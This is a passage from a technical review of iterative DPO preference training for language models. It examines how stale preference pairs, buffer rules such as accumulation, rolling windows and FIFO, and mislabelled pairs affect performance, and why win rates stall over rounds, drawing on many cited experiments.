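Offline DPO did worse here than in maths, achieving 24% to 46% of online DPO's gain, depending on the benchmark and judge. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online training as performing similarly. That fits three of the four combinations of benchmark and judge, but on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, refreshing every 10 steps scored 43.0 and refreshing every step scored 50.4. The 95% confidence intervals extend only about two points either side, so a lag of 10 steps may reduce performance somewhat.

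The chat runs are better evidence of how stale responses affect performance than the maths runs, because the reference model stayed fixed in all the DPO chat runs. For maths, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference along with the generating model in the semi-online and online runs, but not in the offline run. The five-point gap on Math500 therefore reflects both fresher responses and a newer reference.

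Repeated prompts make the chat result harder to interpret, however. The 1,500 training steps amount to about 47 passes over the 1,000 prompts. The online policy answers the same prompts differently as it improves, while the offline policy keeps training on the original model's answers and may learn most of what it can from them in the first few passes. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored best on held-out prompts, which protects the offline run against getting worse with repetition but doesn't give it new answers to learn from. Kim and colleagues, who stopped after three rounds or passes in a different set-up, found a gap of only 4.1 points between on-policy and off-policy data. A developer who makes one or two passes over each round's pairs should probably expect a loss closer to 4.1 points than to the 30 points in the first column.

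In chat, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried refreshing every 100 steps and found training too unstable. That interval covers about three passes over the chat prompts but only a fortieth of a pass over the maths problems. $\beta$ was 0.01 for chat and 0.1 for maths, so the chat policy was held less closely to its reference model. They also used a much smaller epsilon for chat. Epsilon is a constant that limits the Adam optimiser's steps when gradients are tiny, and they found in general that raising it made sudden divergence less common. A hundred steps probably moved the chat policy much further from the model that generated its data than it moved the maths policy. If so, the number of steps is a poor measure of how stale a pair is, unless we also know how far the policy moves in each step.

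Training on fresh responses improved only the skills that the reward measured. After online DPO on the chat prompts alone, the policy's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0. When trained on chat and maths prompts together, the policy scored 57.3 on Math500 and had a 65.6% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as judge. Lanchantin and colleagues ran these tests only with online DPO, so the results don't show whether older responses would have harmed maths performance less.

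The maths runs that sampled from an updated policy also lost variety. Their next-token entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens) fell substantially. The offline run showed no such fall, but its entropy was measured on responses from the frozen original model, so the measurement couldn't have detected one.

### Many short rounds or a few long ones

In ordinary iterative DPO, developers control staleness mainly through the length of a round. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 by splitting a fixed number of preference pairs into different numbers of rounds. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave a higher peak score and more stable training. Shortening the rounds further brought only marginal gains, and they settled on 20,000 pairs per round. At their batch size of 256, that is about 78 steps, which is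 within the range that was harmless in Lanchantin and colleagues' maths runs.

Shen and colleagues suggest that shorter rounds help because both the generating model and the reference are more recent, but their test can't separate the two effects. Some of the gain may come from repeatedly resetting the reference, which acts like a smaller $\beta$. That would also fit their finding that iterative training made responses much longer, a flaw they think eventually limits improvement.

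They had already compared training on the policy's own responses with training on existing responses from other models, using one round of DPO and the same reward model to rank both. On AlpacaEval 2, using the policy's own responses raised the ordinary win rate from 16.4% to 25.2%, but it also lengthened the average answer from 1,623 to 2,198 characters. The length-controlled win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, so controlling for length removed about two thirds of the apparent benefit of on-policy data.

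Shen and colleagues attribute the problem to the similarity between a model's own responses. The chosen and rejected responses had an average similarity of 0.86 when the policy wrote both and 0.64 when other models wrote them, where 1 means identical. The chosen responses had an average log-probability of −108 when they came from the policy and −362 when they came from other models. Shen and colleagues argue that near-identical responses are hard for the reward model to rank, and that forcing the policy to separate them can exaggerate the gradient. Their modified loss sets a larger target margin when the reference model already favours the chosen response, and adds a term that trains the policy to imitate that response. It outperformed ordinary DPO at equal length.

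Yu and colleagues found that training on fresh responses can make a model worse if the labels are poor. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from their vision-language model and built pairs in two ways. Choosing pairs by whether the final answer was correct lowered the average score on three visual reasoning benchmarks from 81.14 to 75.82. Choosing them with a separate checklist for each question raised it to 82.69. Both sets were equally fresh, so the difference of almost seven points came from how the pairs were selected.

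Their comparison of three-stage and single-stage DPO is less informative about staleness, because they don't specify whether they generated new responses between stages. Most of the three-stage gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 48.62 to 51.62, while the perception score fell slightly.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, which first appeared in 2024, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one process generate responses while another trained on slightly older ones. On a standard summarisation task, performance generally fell as the data became more off-policy. Of the losses they tested, online DPO tolerated old data best, and larger policies tolerated it better than smaller ones. With a suitable amount of lag, the method matched the performance of ordinary training in about 25% less time.

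Reinforcement-learning methods that rely on importance weights can be more sensitive to stale data. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that under long lags a few old responses dominate the updates of GRPO and a simpler method, REINFORCE, though a correction kept training stable at up to 128 steps of lag. Other objectives tolerate old samples better. The method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reuses earlier responses and matches or beats GRPO on competition maths and code. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* uses a different objective and reports better results than online DPO, with accuracy that stays high as the lag grows. The harm from a given lag therefore depends on the loss as well as the data.

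### Old prompts with new responses

A policy can generate fresh responses to old prompts, so the effect of prompt age has to be tested separately. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, tested it on the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. They then compared the two in an A/B test with real users.

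The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher breadth than the model trained on older prompts. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engage, and breadth is the average share of time periods in which a user engages at all. An entirely new version of the model released in the same project raised depth by 11.2% and breadth by 8.8%, so the choice of prompts mattered a lot for depth and much less for breadth.

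The policy wrote new responses in both arms, so old preference pairs can't explain the result. But the prompts came from multi-turn chats, so each old prompt included replies from whichever model was live at the time, as well as users' reactions to them. Training on these prompts teaches the new policy to continue conversations it wouldn't have started that way. In single-turn tasks such as maths problems, the prompt contains no model output, so the same penalty need not apply.

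This is one test on one product, and Nie and colleagues don't specify how old the older prompts were. The test also measured engagement rather than accuracy or helpfulness. Still, the finding affects anyone who stores preference pairs from multi-turn conversations, because generating and ranking new responses to the stored prompts would update only the final reply and leave the earlier turns out of date.

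Meta later stopped using online DPO for this stage. In another A/B test, where both methods started from the same checkpoint and used the same data, GRPO increased engagement breadth by 1.52% over online DPO. Nie and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's use of the scores of all sampled responses, whereas DPO uses only a chosen and a rejected response. They also say that several other design choices can matter more than the loss.

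Lanchantin and colleagues found no such advantage in general. Online DPO beat GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both judges, while GRPO did better on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge. Performance barely changed when they extended DPO to pair every correct maths answer with every incorrect one, so that it also used every response. The benefit Meta saw may depend on its finer-grained reward, since a maths answer is only right or wrong.

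### When other models' responses work better

Fresh responses are most useful when the policy can already write good ones. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models for two rounds of DPO. In each round they used either the policy's own responses or existing responses from other models, and tested all four combinations. The same reward model labelled every pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

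| Responses in round 1, then round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Other models' | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| Own | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Other models', then other models' | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Other models', then own | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| Own, then other models' | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| Own, then own | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

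Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through extensive training, always gained more from its own responses than from other models' responses. Zephyr, which had learnt only from example answers, gained more than twice as much from other models' responses as from its own in the first round. After that round, training on its own responses raised its win rate by another 12.5 points, compared with 3.0 points for more responses from other models.

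Phi-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B did better with other models' responses throughout. Those differences are less reliable because many of the gaps between these runs are only one or two points, and the sampling error over 805 prompts is about 0.8 points at a win rate of 5%.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages of alignment. Early on, a model has learned little about the judge's preferences and benefits from varied responses. Later, it benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than the existing data from other models. In the first round, the Llama responses raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did. After a first round on the existing data, the Llama responses raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses and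 3.0 for another round on the existing data.

In this comparison, responses from another model with good answers provide more than half of the second-round advantage of Zephyr's own responses. The remaining four points or so seem to come from being on-policy, though Zephyr's responses may also have differed from Llama's in other ways.

Sun and colleagues turn this into a test that developers can run before a round. For each prompt, they compare the policy's responses with the other available responses and count how often the reward model ranks each higher. If the policy's responses win more often, the test predicts that on-policy data will work better. It predicted the better choice for Llama-3 and for Zephyr's first round, but failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The policy's responses then won 58% of comparisons, but training on other models' responses gave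 the larger gain.

These results don't justify keeping stale pairs in general. The off-policy responses in this study came from a varied set of other models, some of them much stronger than the policy in training. A policy's own old responses usually come from a weaker version of the same model, so they offer neither better answers nor much new variety. If training has worked, the old responses should lose to the policy's current ones under Sun and colleagues' test. If the policy has deteriorated, its earlier responses may be better.

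### Learning from weaker models

A policy can improve by training on responses worse than its own, if one response in each pair is clearly better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tested this with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model trained on example answers but not on preferences. When the chosen responses came from a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, DPO gave an average score 0.4 points higher than DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data, whose chosen responses were produced using strong models. When they came from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose by 5.5 points, even though Llama was less accurate than Tülu on those problems.

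This weakens the argument that old pairs are useless once the policy writes better responses than the ones they contain. A policy can learn from the direction of the difference between two poor responses, as in the earlier example where a policy extrapolates from a comparison to a response outside the data. But the experiment compared two fixed datasets, so it doesn't show how training on weak pairs compares with training on fresh responses from the policy.

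The benefit also depends on which models supply the contrasting responses. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) trained small models on preference pairs whose responses came from just two models, usually a larger and a smaller one from the same family. For Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, five such datasets raised the average score across seven benchmarks by a mean of 0.55 points, while a preference dataset from a mixture of models raised it by 3.18. The best two-model dataset, from the OLMo 2 family, raised it by 1.32. Much of the mixture's advantage came from an instruction-following test, where it raised the score by 9.2 points, compared with an average of 2.3 for the two-model datasets.

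That finding is less encouraging for a buffer of old rounds. Stale pairs all come from versions of one policy, which probably resemble each other more than models from different families do. In the usual recipe, the chosen and rejected responses also come from the same version, so they differ because of random sampling. The recipe in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* relies on a more systematic gap in quality. Evidence that a weak model's responses can be useful therefore doesn't establish whether old rounds supply enough contrast.

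Developers of recent open models deliberately use pairs from other models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the preference data for the reasoning version of the Olmo 3 language model pair responses from models of differing reasoning ability. For the version that answers without extended reasoning, the developers added pairs judged by a language model and drawn from a more varied pool of models. They found that the two kinds of data complemented each other, and chose the final mixture by experiment. They use these pairs for their quality gap and variety. A developer would need to check that a store of old pairs has both before expecting the same benefit.

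### How much lag is harmless?

The DPO experiments give three approximate limits, which look different depending on whether lag is counted in training steps or in data:

| Setting | Longest interval with little measured loss | Data between refreshes | With longer intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 8B Llama | 100 steps | 6,400 problems | a clear loss if the model never refreshes; nothing tested in between |
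| Chat, 8B Llama | 5 to 10 steps | 160 to 320 prompts | unstable at 100 steps |
| Chat, 7B Mistral | about 78 steps | 20,000 pairs | lower peak and less stable training |

The two chat limits differ about tenfold in steps and more than 60-fold in data. The Llama runs repeated a small set of prompts with a fixed reference and a very small $\beta$, while the Mistral runs used far more data and reset the reference every round. A developer can't apply a step limit from one set-up to another.

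For maths with a reliable checker, a lag of 100 steps seems safe at these settings. For chat with a learned reward model, the safe range is less certain, but rounds of tens of steps are a reasonable starting point. For a weak model at the start of preference training, good and varied responses from other models may help more than fresh responses of its own. In multi-turn chat, the prompts need refreshing too.

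These limits apply to data that the policy uses before the next refresh, but a buffer keeps data for longer. With rounds of 78 steps, a pair from the previous round would be between 78 and 156 steps old when the policy trains on it, and a pair from two rounds back would be up to 234 steps old. Lags beyond 100 steps are in the range that Lanchantin and colleagues did not test in their maths runs. A buffer that mixes old and fresh pairs should reduce performance less than their offline gap suggests, because the fresh pairs still cover the policy's current responses, and their offline policy had no fresh pairs.

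## What do iterative systems keep from one round to the next?

Some iterative systems train each round only on new pairs, some keep every pair they have made, and a few keep a window of recent rounds or a fixed-size buffer. The choice determines how old the training data gets, how often training uses each pair and how much compute a round takes.

Developers have good reason to reuse pairs because new ones take a lot of work to produce. Zhang and colleagues point out that iterative DPO has to repeat generation and annotation in every round. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter model write four responses to each prompt and score each response three times. That is 16 generated texts per prompt, and a prompt yields no pair if its best and worst responses get the same score.

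### Five rules for the buffer

Whatever the rule, a round has the same three steps:

1. The policy and the judge produce a set of new pairs, $D_t$.
2. The developers update the preference buffer, $B_t$, which is the store of pairs available for training in round $t$.
3. DPO trains on pairs from $B_t$, with a chosen starting checkpoint and reference model.

The rules differ in the second step:

| Rule | Buffer in round $t$ |
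|---|---|
| Fresh-only training | $B_t=D_t$ |
| Accumulation | $B_t=B_{t-1}\cup D_t$ |
| Rolling buffer of $K$ rounds | $B_t=D_{t-K+1}\cup\dots\cup D_t$ |
| First-in-first-out buffer of $M$ pairs | add $D_t$ to $B_{t-1}$, then delete the oldest pairs until $M$ remain |
| Fixed seed set | $B_t=D_{\text{seed}}\cup D_t$ |

The third step matters as much as the second. With accumulation, training can restart from the original model each round, because the buffer still holds everything the policy needs to relearn. If the original model is also the reference, old and new pairs start with the same weight. If training continues from the latest checkpoint, the policy has already learned most of the old pairs, and whether they still carry weight depends on the reference.

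The other four rules delete pairs, so only the model's weights retain what it learned from them. Training under these rules therefore normally continues from the latest checkpoint. Either reference model can be used, and published systems with similar buffers differ in which one they use.

### How often training uses each pair

Suppose each round adds $N$ new pairs to the buffer, then trains on $N$ pairs sampled uniformly from it. If the system keeps every pair, the buffer holds $tN$ pairs in round $t$, so the newest pairs make up $1/t$ of it and training uses each pair $1/t$ times on average. Over five rounds, training uses a first-round pair $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14+\tfrac15\approx2.28$ times on average, and a fifth-round pair 0.2 times.

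The table gives the average number of times a pair is used over five rounds, grouped by the round that produced it. The last row assumes a seed set of $N$ pairs.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh-only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accumulation | 2.28 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Last two rounds | 1.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Last three rounds | 1.83 | 1.17 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
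| Seed set plus new pairs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row, each seed pair gets 2.5 uses, because it is in the buffer every time.

Accumulation with uniform draws trains on pairs from the earliest policy, usually the weakest, more than any others. It also wastes money. Developers pay to generate and rank all of the fifth round's pairs, but if a round never draws the same pair twice, 80% of them are not used in training.

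A rolling buffer avoids most of this. Once it is full, a pair is $1/K$ as likely to be sampled in a given round as it would be under fresh-only training, but it stays for $K$ rounds, so it is still used once on average. The window length therefore affects when a pair is used but not how often. To use each pair twice on average, developers have to draw $2N$ samples a round. The average age of a sampled pair is $(K-1)/2$ rounds, or half a round for $K=2$. Under accumulation, the average age in round $t$ is $(t-1)/2$, which reaches two rounds by round 5 and keeps growing.

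Developers could instead make a full pass over the buffer in every round, so that no pair goes unused. The cost then depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Pairs processed in 5 rounds | Pairs processed in 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh-only | $5N$ | $10N$ |
| Last two rounds | $9N$ | $19N$ |
| Accumulation | $15N$ | $55N$ |

Accumulation takes $NT(T+1)/2$ samples over $T$ rounds, so the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. The newest pairs get a full pass, but they make up only a fifth of the training in round 5. Reserving half of the samples for new pairs and drawing the rest from old ones requires less training. With $N$ samples a round, a fifth-round pair is then used 0.5 times on average in that round, instead of 0.2.

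The calculations assume rounds of equal size, but rounds in real systems often differ. Yuan and colleagues got 3,964 pairs from one round and 6,942 from the next. Unequal rounds matter most for a buffer with a fixed number of pairs. A buffer of 20,000 pairs covers two rounds if each supplies 10,000. If the supply falls to 4,000 a round, as it can in maths once the policy solves many problems on every attempt, the same buffer will eventually cover five rounds. The buffer then holds older data just as the policy improves, so developers who want to limit the data's age would do better to set the buffer's size in rounds.

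### Keeping only the new pairs

Yuan and colleagues used the simplest rule, starting each DPO round from the previous model and training only on that model's pairs. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples to get the first model, which wrote and scored the 3,964 pairs used to train the second. The second model produced the 6,942 pairs used to train the third.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, without length control, rose from 9.94% for the first model to 15.38% for the second and 20.44% for the third, so training on fresh pairs alone can work for two rounds. Because these results compare successive models rather than buffer rules, we can't tell from them whether adding the first model's pairs to the last round would have done any harm.

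There is an extra reason to drop old pairs in Yuan and colleagues' system, because the policy is also the judge. They found that it agreed better with human rankings after each round, so the older pairs have both older responses and labels from a worse judge. Some of the original human-written data stayed in use, though. A fixed model wrote the prompts for each round, and six of the eight examples it was given each time came from that data.

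*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this loop, in which labels go out of date even faster. The policy scores a response by its own log-probability, and each round fits the difference between two responses' scores. If a pair's log-probabilities are −40 and −42, the stored difference is 2. After an update, the same responses might have log-probabilities of −35 and −45, a difference of 10. Keeping old responses would therefore mean scoring them again every round. The analysis also resets the reference to the current policy each round.

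### Keeping everything

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the theoretical case for keeping data from every round. In each round, its algorithm, Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback (GSHF), fits a reward function to an initial dataset and every pair collected since, then computes the best policy under that reward, always with the original fine-tuned model as the reference. For each new prompt, this policy generates one response and a second policy generates the other. Unless the initial data already cover the problem well, the algorithm picks a second policy that differs from the first where the stored pairs leave the reward most uncertain.

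GSHF therefore uses old pairs both to help estimate the reward and to identify comparisons it no longer needs to collect.

Deleting old pairs can lose information that later rounds don't replace. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as accuracy and politeness. After $n$ comparisons between responses that differ only by one unit of accuracy, the uncertainty about accuracy's weight is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda+n}$, where $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\lambda=1$, 10,000 such comparisons in round 1 reduce the uncertainty from 1 to about 0.01. If both responses in every later pair are equally accurate, the uncertainty in round 5 is still about 0.01 for an algorithm that keeps the old pairs, but 1 for an algorithm that deletes them.

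This applies fully only to a learner that retrains from scratch on its stored pairs each round. A DPO policy that continues from its latest checkpoint also keeps what it has learnt in its weights, at least until later training overwrites it.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned the theory into a practical method for training Llama-3-8B, with three rounds of 20,000 prompts. Instead of using a second policy, they sampled several responses at two levels of randomness and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They dropped pairs of identical responses. The algorithm as published trains on all the pairs collected so far and always uses the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

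In their experiments, Dong and colleagues changed one detail by starting each round from the latest checkpoint instead of the original model. They report that this trains the policy on the same data in a different order, halves the training time and doesn't reduce performance.

The size of that saving suggests that each round trained only on its own pairs. That would take 60,000 pairs in total, half of the 120,000 needed to restart from the original model each round and pass over all the pairs so far (20,000, then 40,000, then 60,000). If the saving came from there, the recipe collects pairs across rounds but trains only on the fresh ones, with a fixed reference model. This reading isn't certain, because Dong and colleagues also describe each round as two passes over "the historical data". It is worth checking the code before citing the recipe as evidence for keeping old pairs.

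The resulting model had a length-controlled win rate of 31.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO and 10.2% before preference training. These results compare iterative with offline training, so they provide little evidence about what to keep between rounds.

### A window of two rounds

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which builds preference pairs without a judge. The chosen response always comes from the dataset used for supervised fine-tuning, and the rejected response comes from the latest policy. Training stops changing the policy once its responses match the dataset's. SPIN's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's policy as both the starting point and the reference.

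Chen and colleagues' published algorithm trains only on responses from the current iteration, but their experiments also included responses from the previous one. They therefore trained on 50,000 pairs in the first iteration and 100,000 in each of the next three. They made two passes over the data in each iteration, so the four iterations processed 700,000 pairs, compared with 400,000 under the published algorithm.

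In SPIN, only the rejected response in an old pair becomes stale, since the chosen response never changes. But SPIN uses the same 50,000 prompts in every iteration, so the window also repeats the chosen responses. Over four iterations, training uses each chosen response 14 times instead of eight. Any benefit from the window could therefore come from the extra training on chosen responses rather than from the old rejected ones.

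Chen and colleagues also tried training for longer on the first iteration's data. Most of the improvement came in the first two passes, and further passes never matched the second iteration's performance. Fresh responses apparently helped more than repetition, although the second iteration's newer reference model may also have contributed.

In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) directly compare a window of one with a window of two. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, with a variant of SPIN and kept the total at 100,000 pairs from the second iteration onwards. With a window of two, half of the rejected responses came from each of the last two policies, so older responses replaced newer ones rather than adding to them. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks.

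| Iteration | Latest policy only | Last two policies |
|---|---|---|
| First | 46.63 | 46.65 |
| Second | 46.57 | 47.19 |
| Third | 46.69 | 47.60 |

Scores hardly moved when the responses came only from the latest policy, but rose by about a point when they came from two policies. The amount of data was the same in both cases, so extra training on the chosen responses can't explain the difference.

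The result is still weak evidence. More than half of the final gap comes from the maths test GSM8K, where the scores were 21.23 and 18.12. The two set-ups should be identical in the first iteration, because there is only one earlier policy. Their GSM8K scores already differed by 1.13 points then, which gives a rough idea of how much the score varies between runs. The method also never pairs two of the policy's own responses, whereas ordinary iterative DPO does.

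Alami and colleagues went further and drew rejected responses equally from all past policies. This follows fictitious play, a game theory method in which a player responds to the average of an opponent's past behaviour instead of its latest move. They see this averaging as a way to smooth training and avoid abrupt changes between iterations. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, their variant gained slightly in writing, humanities and science, and lost slightly in reasoning. Plain SPIN gained more, mainly in writing, role-play and science.

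Their variant also uses an unusual reference, which combines the log-probabilities of the previous policy (weighted 95%) and the original model (5%). As a result, a pair that the policy has learnt keeps only a twentieth of its margin from one iteration to the next. They found that weighting the original model above 20% kept the policy too close to that model for scores to improve much.

### Capped buffers and experience replay

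Buffers that drop their oldest items come from reinforcement learning, where the technique is called experience replay. An agent stores what it did, what happened and what reward it received, then trains on random samples from the store. This lets it learn from each experience more than once, and random samples are more varied than a run of consecutive moments. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which learnt to play Atari games, kept the most recent million steps of play.

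*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (Fedus et al., 2020) separates the capacity of a replay buffer from the age of the oldest policy in it, measured as the number of training updates since that policy acted. A larger buffer usually contains older policies. If a buffer holds a million steps and the agent makes one update for every four new steps, the oldest policy is 250,000 updates old, and doubling the capacity doubles the age.

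Fedus and colleagues varied the buffer's capacity and the age of its oldest policy independently. They found that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, generally did better with a larger buffer when the age was fixed, and with a younger oldest policy when the capacity was fixed. The original DQN gained little from a larger buffer. They traced this difference to one component of Rainbow, which learns from the rewards of several consecutive steps at once.

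This means there are two ways to fill a larger buffer of preference data. Keeping more rounds makes the data older. Generating more pairs per round avoids this but costs more. The Atari results favour generating more pairs, if the budget allows it. They may not carry over to DPO, however, because the Atari agents learn to predict future rewards, while DPO learns from comparisons.

*SVSR* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes such a buffer for DPO training that aims to teach a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model to check and correct its own reasoning. The buffer starts with pairs derived from the supervised training data, plus an optional small set of hand-picked pairs. In each iteration, the current policy generates new reasoning, a stronger model ranks it, and the new pairs go into the buffer. When the buffer is full, the developers can delete the oldest pairs first, or choose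 pairs by their contribution to the loss or the gap between their scores. Training then continues from the latest policy for a fixed number of steps, with the supervised model as a fixed reference.

Here, seed pairs and recent pairs share one buffer, so strict first-in-first-out deletion would remove the seed pairs first. A developer who wants to keep them would have to store them separately.

The average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.8 after supervised training to 62.5 after the DPO stage. Qian and colleagues don't give the buffer's size or compare deletion rules, and their appendix describes something closer to fresh-only training, which uses a new subset of the data in every iteration. Their results support refreshing the data in general but don't show which pairs to delete.

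*PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests ways to push a trained robot policy towards behaviour it almost never shows, such as lifting an object much higher than usual. One of the methods it compares with its own is an iterative version of Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to policies that generate movements by removing noise step by step. This version keeps two first-in-first-out buffers, one with 40 preferred episodes and one with 50 negative episodes. It uses the previous policy as both the starting point and the reference.

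Each iteration supplied 50 ranked episodes, and the top 40% of the successful ones entered the preferred buffer. If every episode succeeded, 20 entered and the buffer covered two iterations. If half succeeded, 10 entered and the buffer covered four. The buffer therefore held older data when the policy succeeded less often.

During training, the system paired preferred and negative episodes at random, which can produce wrong labels even when the rankings are correct. Suppose the user prefers faster movements. A 15-second episode may be among the best in the first iteration, while a 12-second episode is among the worst in the third. If training pairs them, it will push the robot towards the slower movement. Storing complete pairs, as language-model systems usually do, avoids this problem.

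Rho and colleagues report that their changes made DPO much more stable, but they made several at once. Besides adding the buffers, they capped how far the loss could push the policy away from negative episodes, limited the size of each gradient and averaged the policy's weights over time. The cap addresses the failure they describe, in which the loss improves only because negative episodes become less likely, and it may well account for most of the gain in stability. Even if the buffers helped, a rule that works for 90 robot episodes might not suit tens of thousands of text responses.

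### Different data for the judge and the policy

Some developers keep old comparisons for the reward model but don't train the policy on them directly. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta started Llama 2's reward model data with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them throughout, which amounts to a very large fixed seed set. Meta trained the policy with reinforcement learning and on its own best-scoring responses, not with DPO, so the old comparisons influenced the policy only through the reward model's scores.

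Meta used DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that in each round the reward model was trained on all the preference data accumulated so far, while DPO used mainly the most recent batches, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. This is close to a rolling buffer for DPO, and the stated reason for it is that recent data match the policy being trained more closely.

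The division makes sense because the two models have different tasks. A reward model has to rank whatever the policy might write, including mistakes the policy no longer makes, so old pairs widen the range over which its scores are reliable. The policy mostly needs to choose between the responses it writes now.

Rho and colleagues propose an alternative to DPO that divides the data in a similar way within a single policy. They train the policy to imitate two sets of episodes, then amplify the difference between what it learns from each. In their simulated experiments with a large pretrained robot model, the first set is a first-in-first-out buffer of 40 preferred episodes, which indicates what the user currently wants. The second set keeps every successful episode from all iterations to preserve variety. About 71% of the training samples come from the recent buffer and 29% from the full history.

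## Why do win rates stall after a few rounds, and is old data to blame?

Old pairs can't be the main cause of the best-documented stalls, because progress also slows or reverses in systems that train each round only on new pairs. There is better evidence that stalls come from wrong labels, which do more damage when the reference model is updated every round, and from reward models that rank the policy's newer responses badly. In maths, the policy may also run out of problems that it still gets wrong.

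### Three stalls

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B Chat for four rounds on about 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K. In each round, the latest model wrote 30 solutions to every problem, and they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones to make 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. They added a term to the DPO loss that trains the model to imitate the chosen solution. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after the first round, then to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%.

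The first round removed 39% of the model's remaining errors, the second 18%, the third 14% and the fourth less than 3%. Because the share of errors removed also fell, the slowdown isn't accounted for by the fact that gains have to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds, and its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in round two to 23.4% in round three. They used 12,000 examples from a public dataset of helpful conversations. After each round, the policy wrote new responses and a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. Fu and Xue then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10% of pairs to imitate labelling errors.

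Other measures fell by different amounts. The win rate against the starting model dropped from 61.5% to 59.7% on 1,000 test prompts. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so this drop could be chance. On 1,000 prompts from a different dataset, the win rate dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%, which is much less likely to be chance.

The third case is *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026), which applies a version of SPIN to writing spreadsheet formulas and uses the dataset's reference formulas as the chosen responses. The share of outputs that exactly matched the reference formula rose by 2.4 points in the second round, 1.6 in the third and 0.8 in the fourth.

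| System | Pairs used in each round | Reference model | Result after each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, Llama 2 70B | new pairs only | previous policy | 73.1, 78.0, 81.1, 81.6 (accuracy) |
| Helpful chat, Llama 3.2 3B | new pairs only | previous policy | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 (win rate against the starting model) |
| Spreadsheet formulas, Llama 3.1 8B | last two rounds | previous policy | 70.1, 72.5, 74.1, 74.9 (exact match) |

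Accumulated pairs can't explain the first two stalls. They could have contributed to the third, but for the last round Xie also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value and raised the coefficient corresponding to $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5. With $\beta=5$, a pair loses more than 98% of its initial weight once its margin reaches 1, so the last round may have been able to change the policy only slightly.

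Some stalls are partly an effect of measuring progress by win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, once a policy is ahead of a fixed opponent, each further gain in reward adds less to its win rate. A policy that already wins nine times in ten can therefore keep improving while its win rate barely moves. This can't explain the decline Fu and Xue report, which began at a win rate of 28.7%.

### Do old pairs slow training down?

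Old pairs could still slow a system that keeps them. If the system accumulates pairs and samples them uniformly, the newest pairs make up a shrinking share of each round's training data, and resetting the reference makes the policy learn old comparisons again. Measuring the slowdown would require comparing accumulation, a rolling buffer and training on only the latest round's pairs, all from the same checkpoint with the same compute. None of the studies discussed so far made this comparison.

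The closest evidence is a comparison by Alami and colleagues, in which training on data from the last two rounds scored slightly higher than training on the same amount of data from only the latest round. This is weak evidence that old data is not to blame for the stall.

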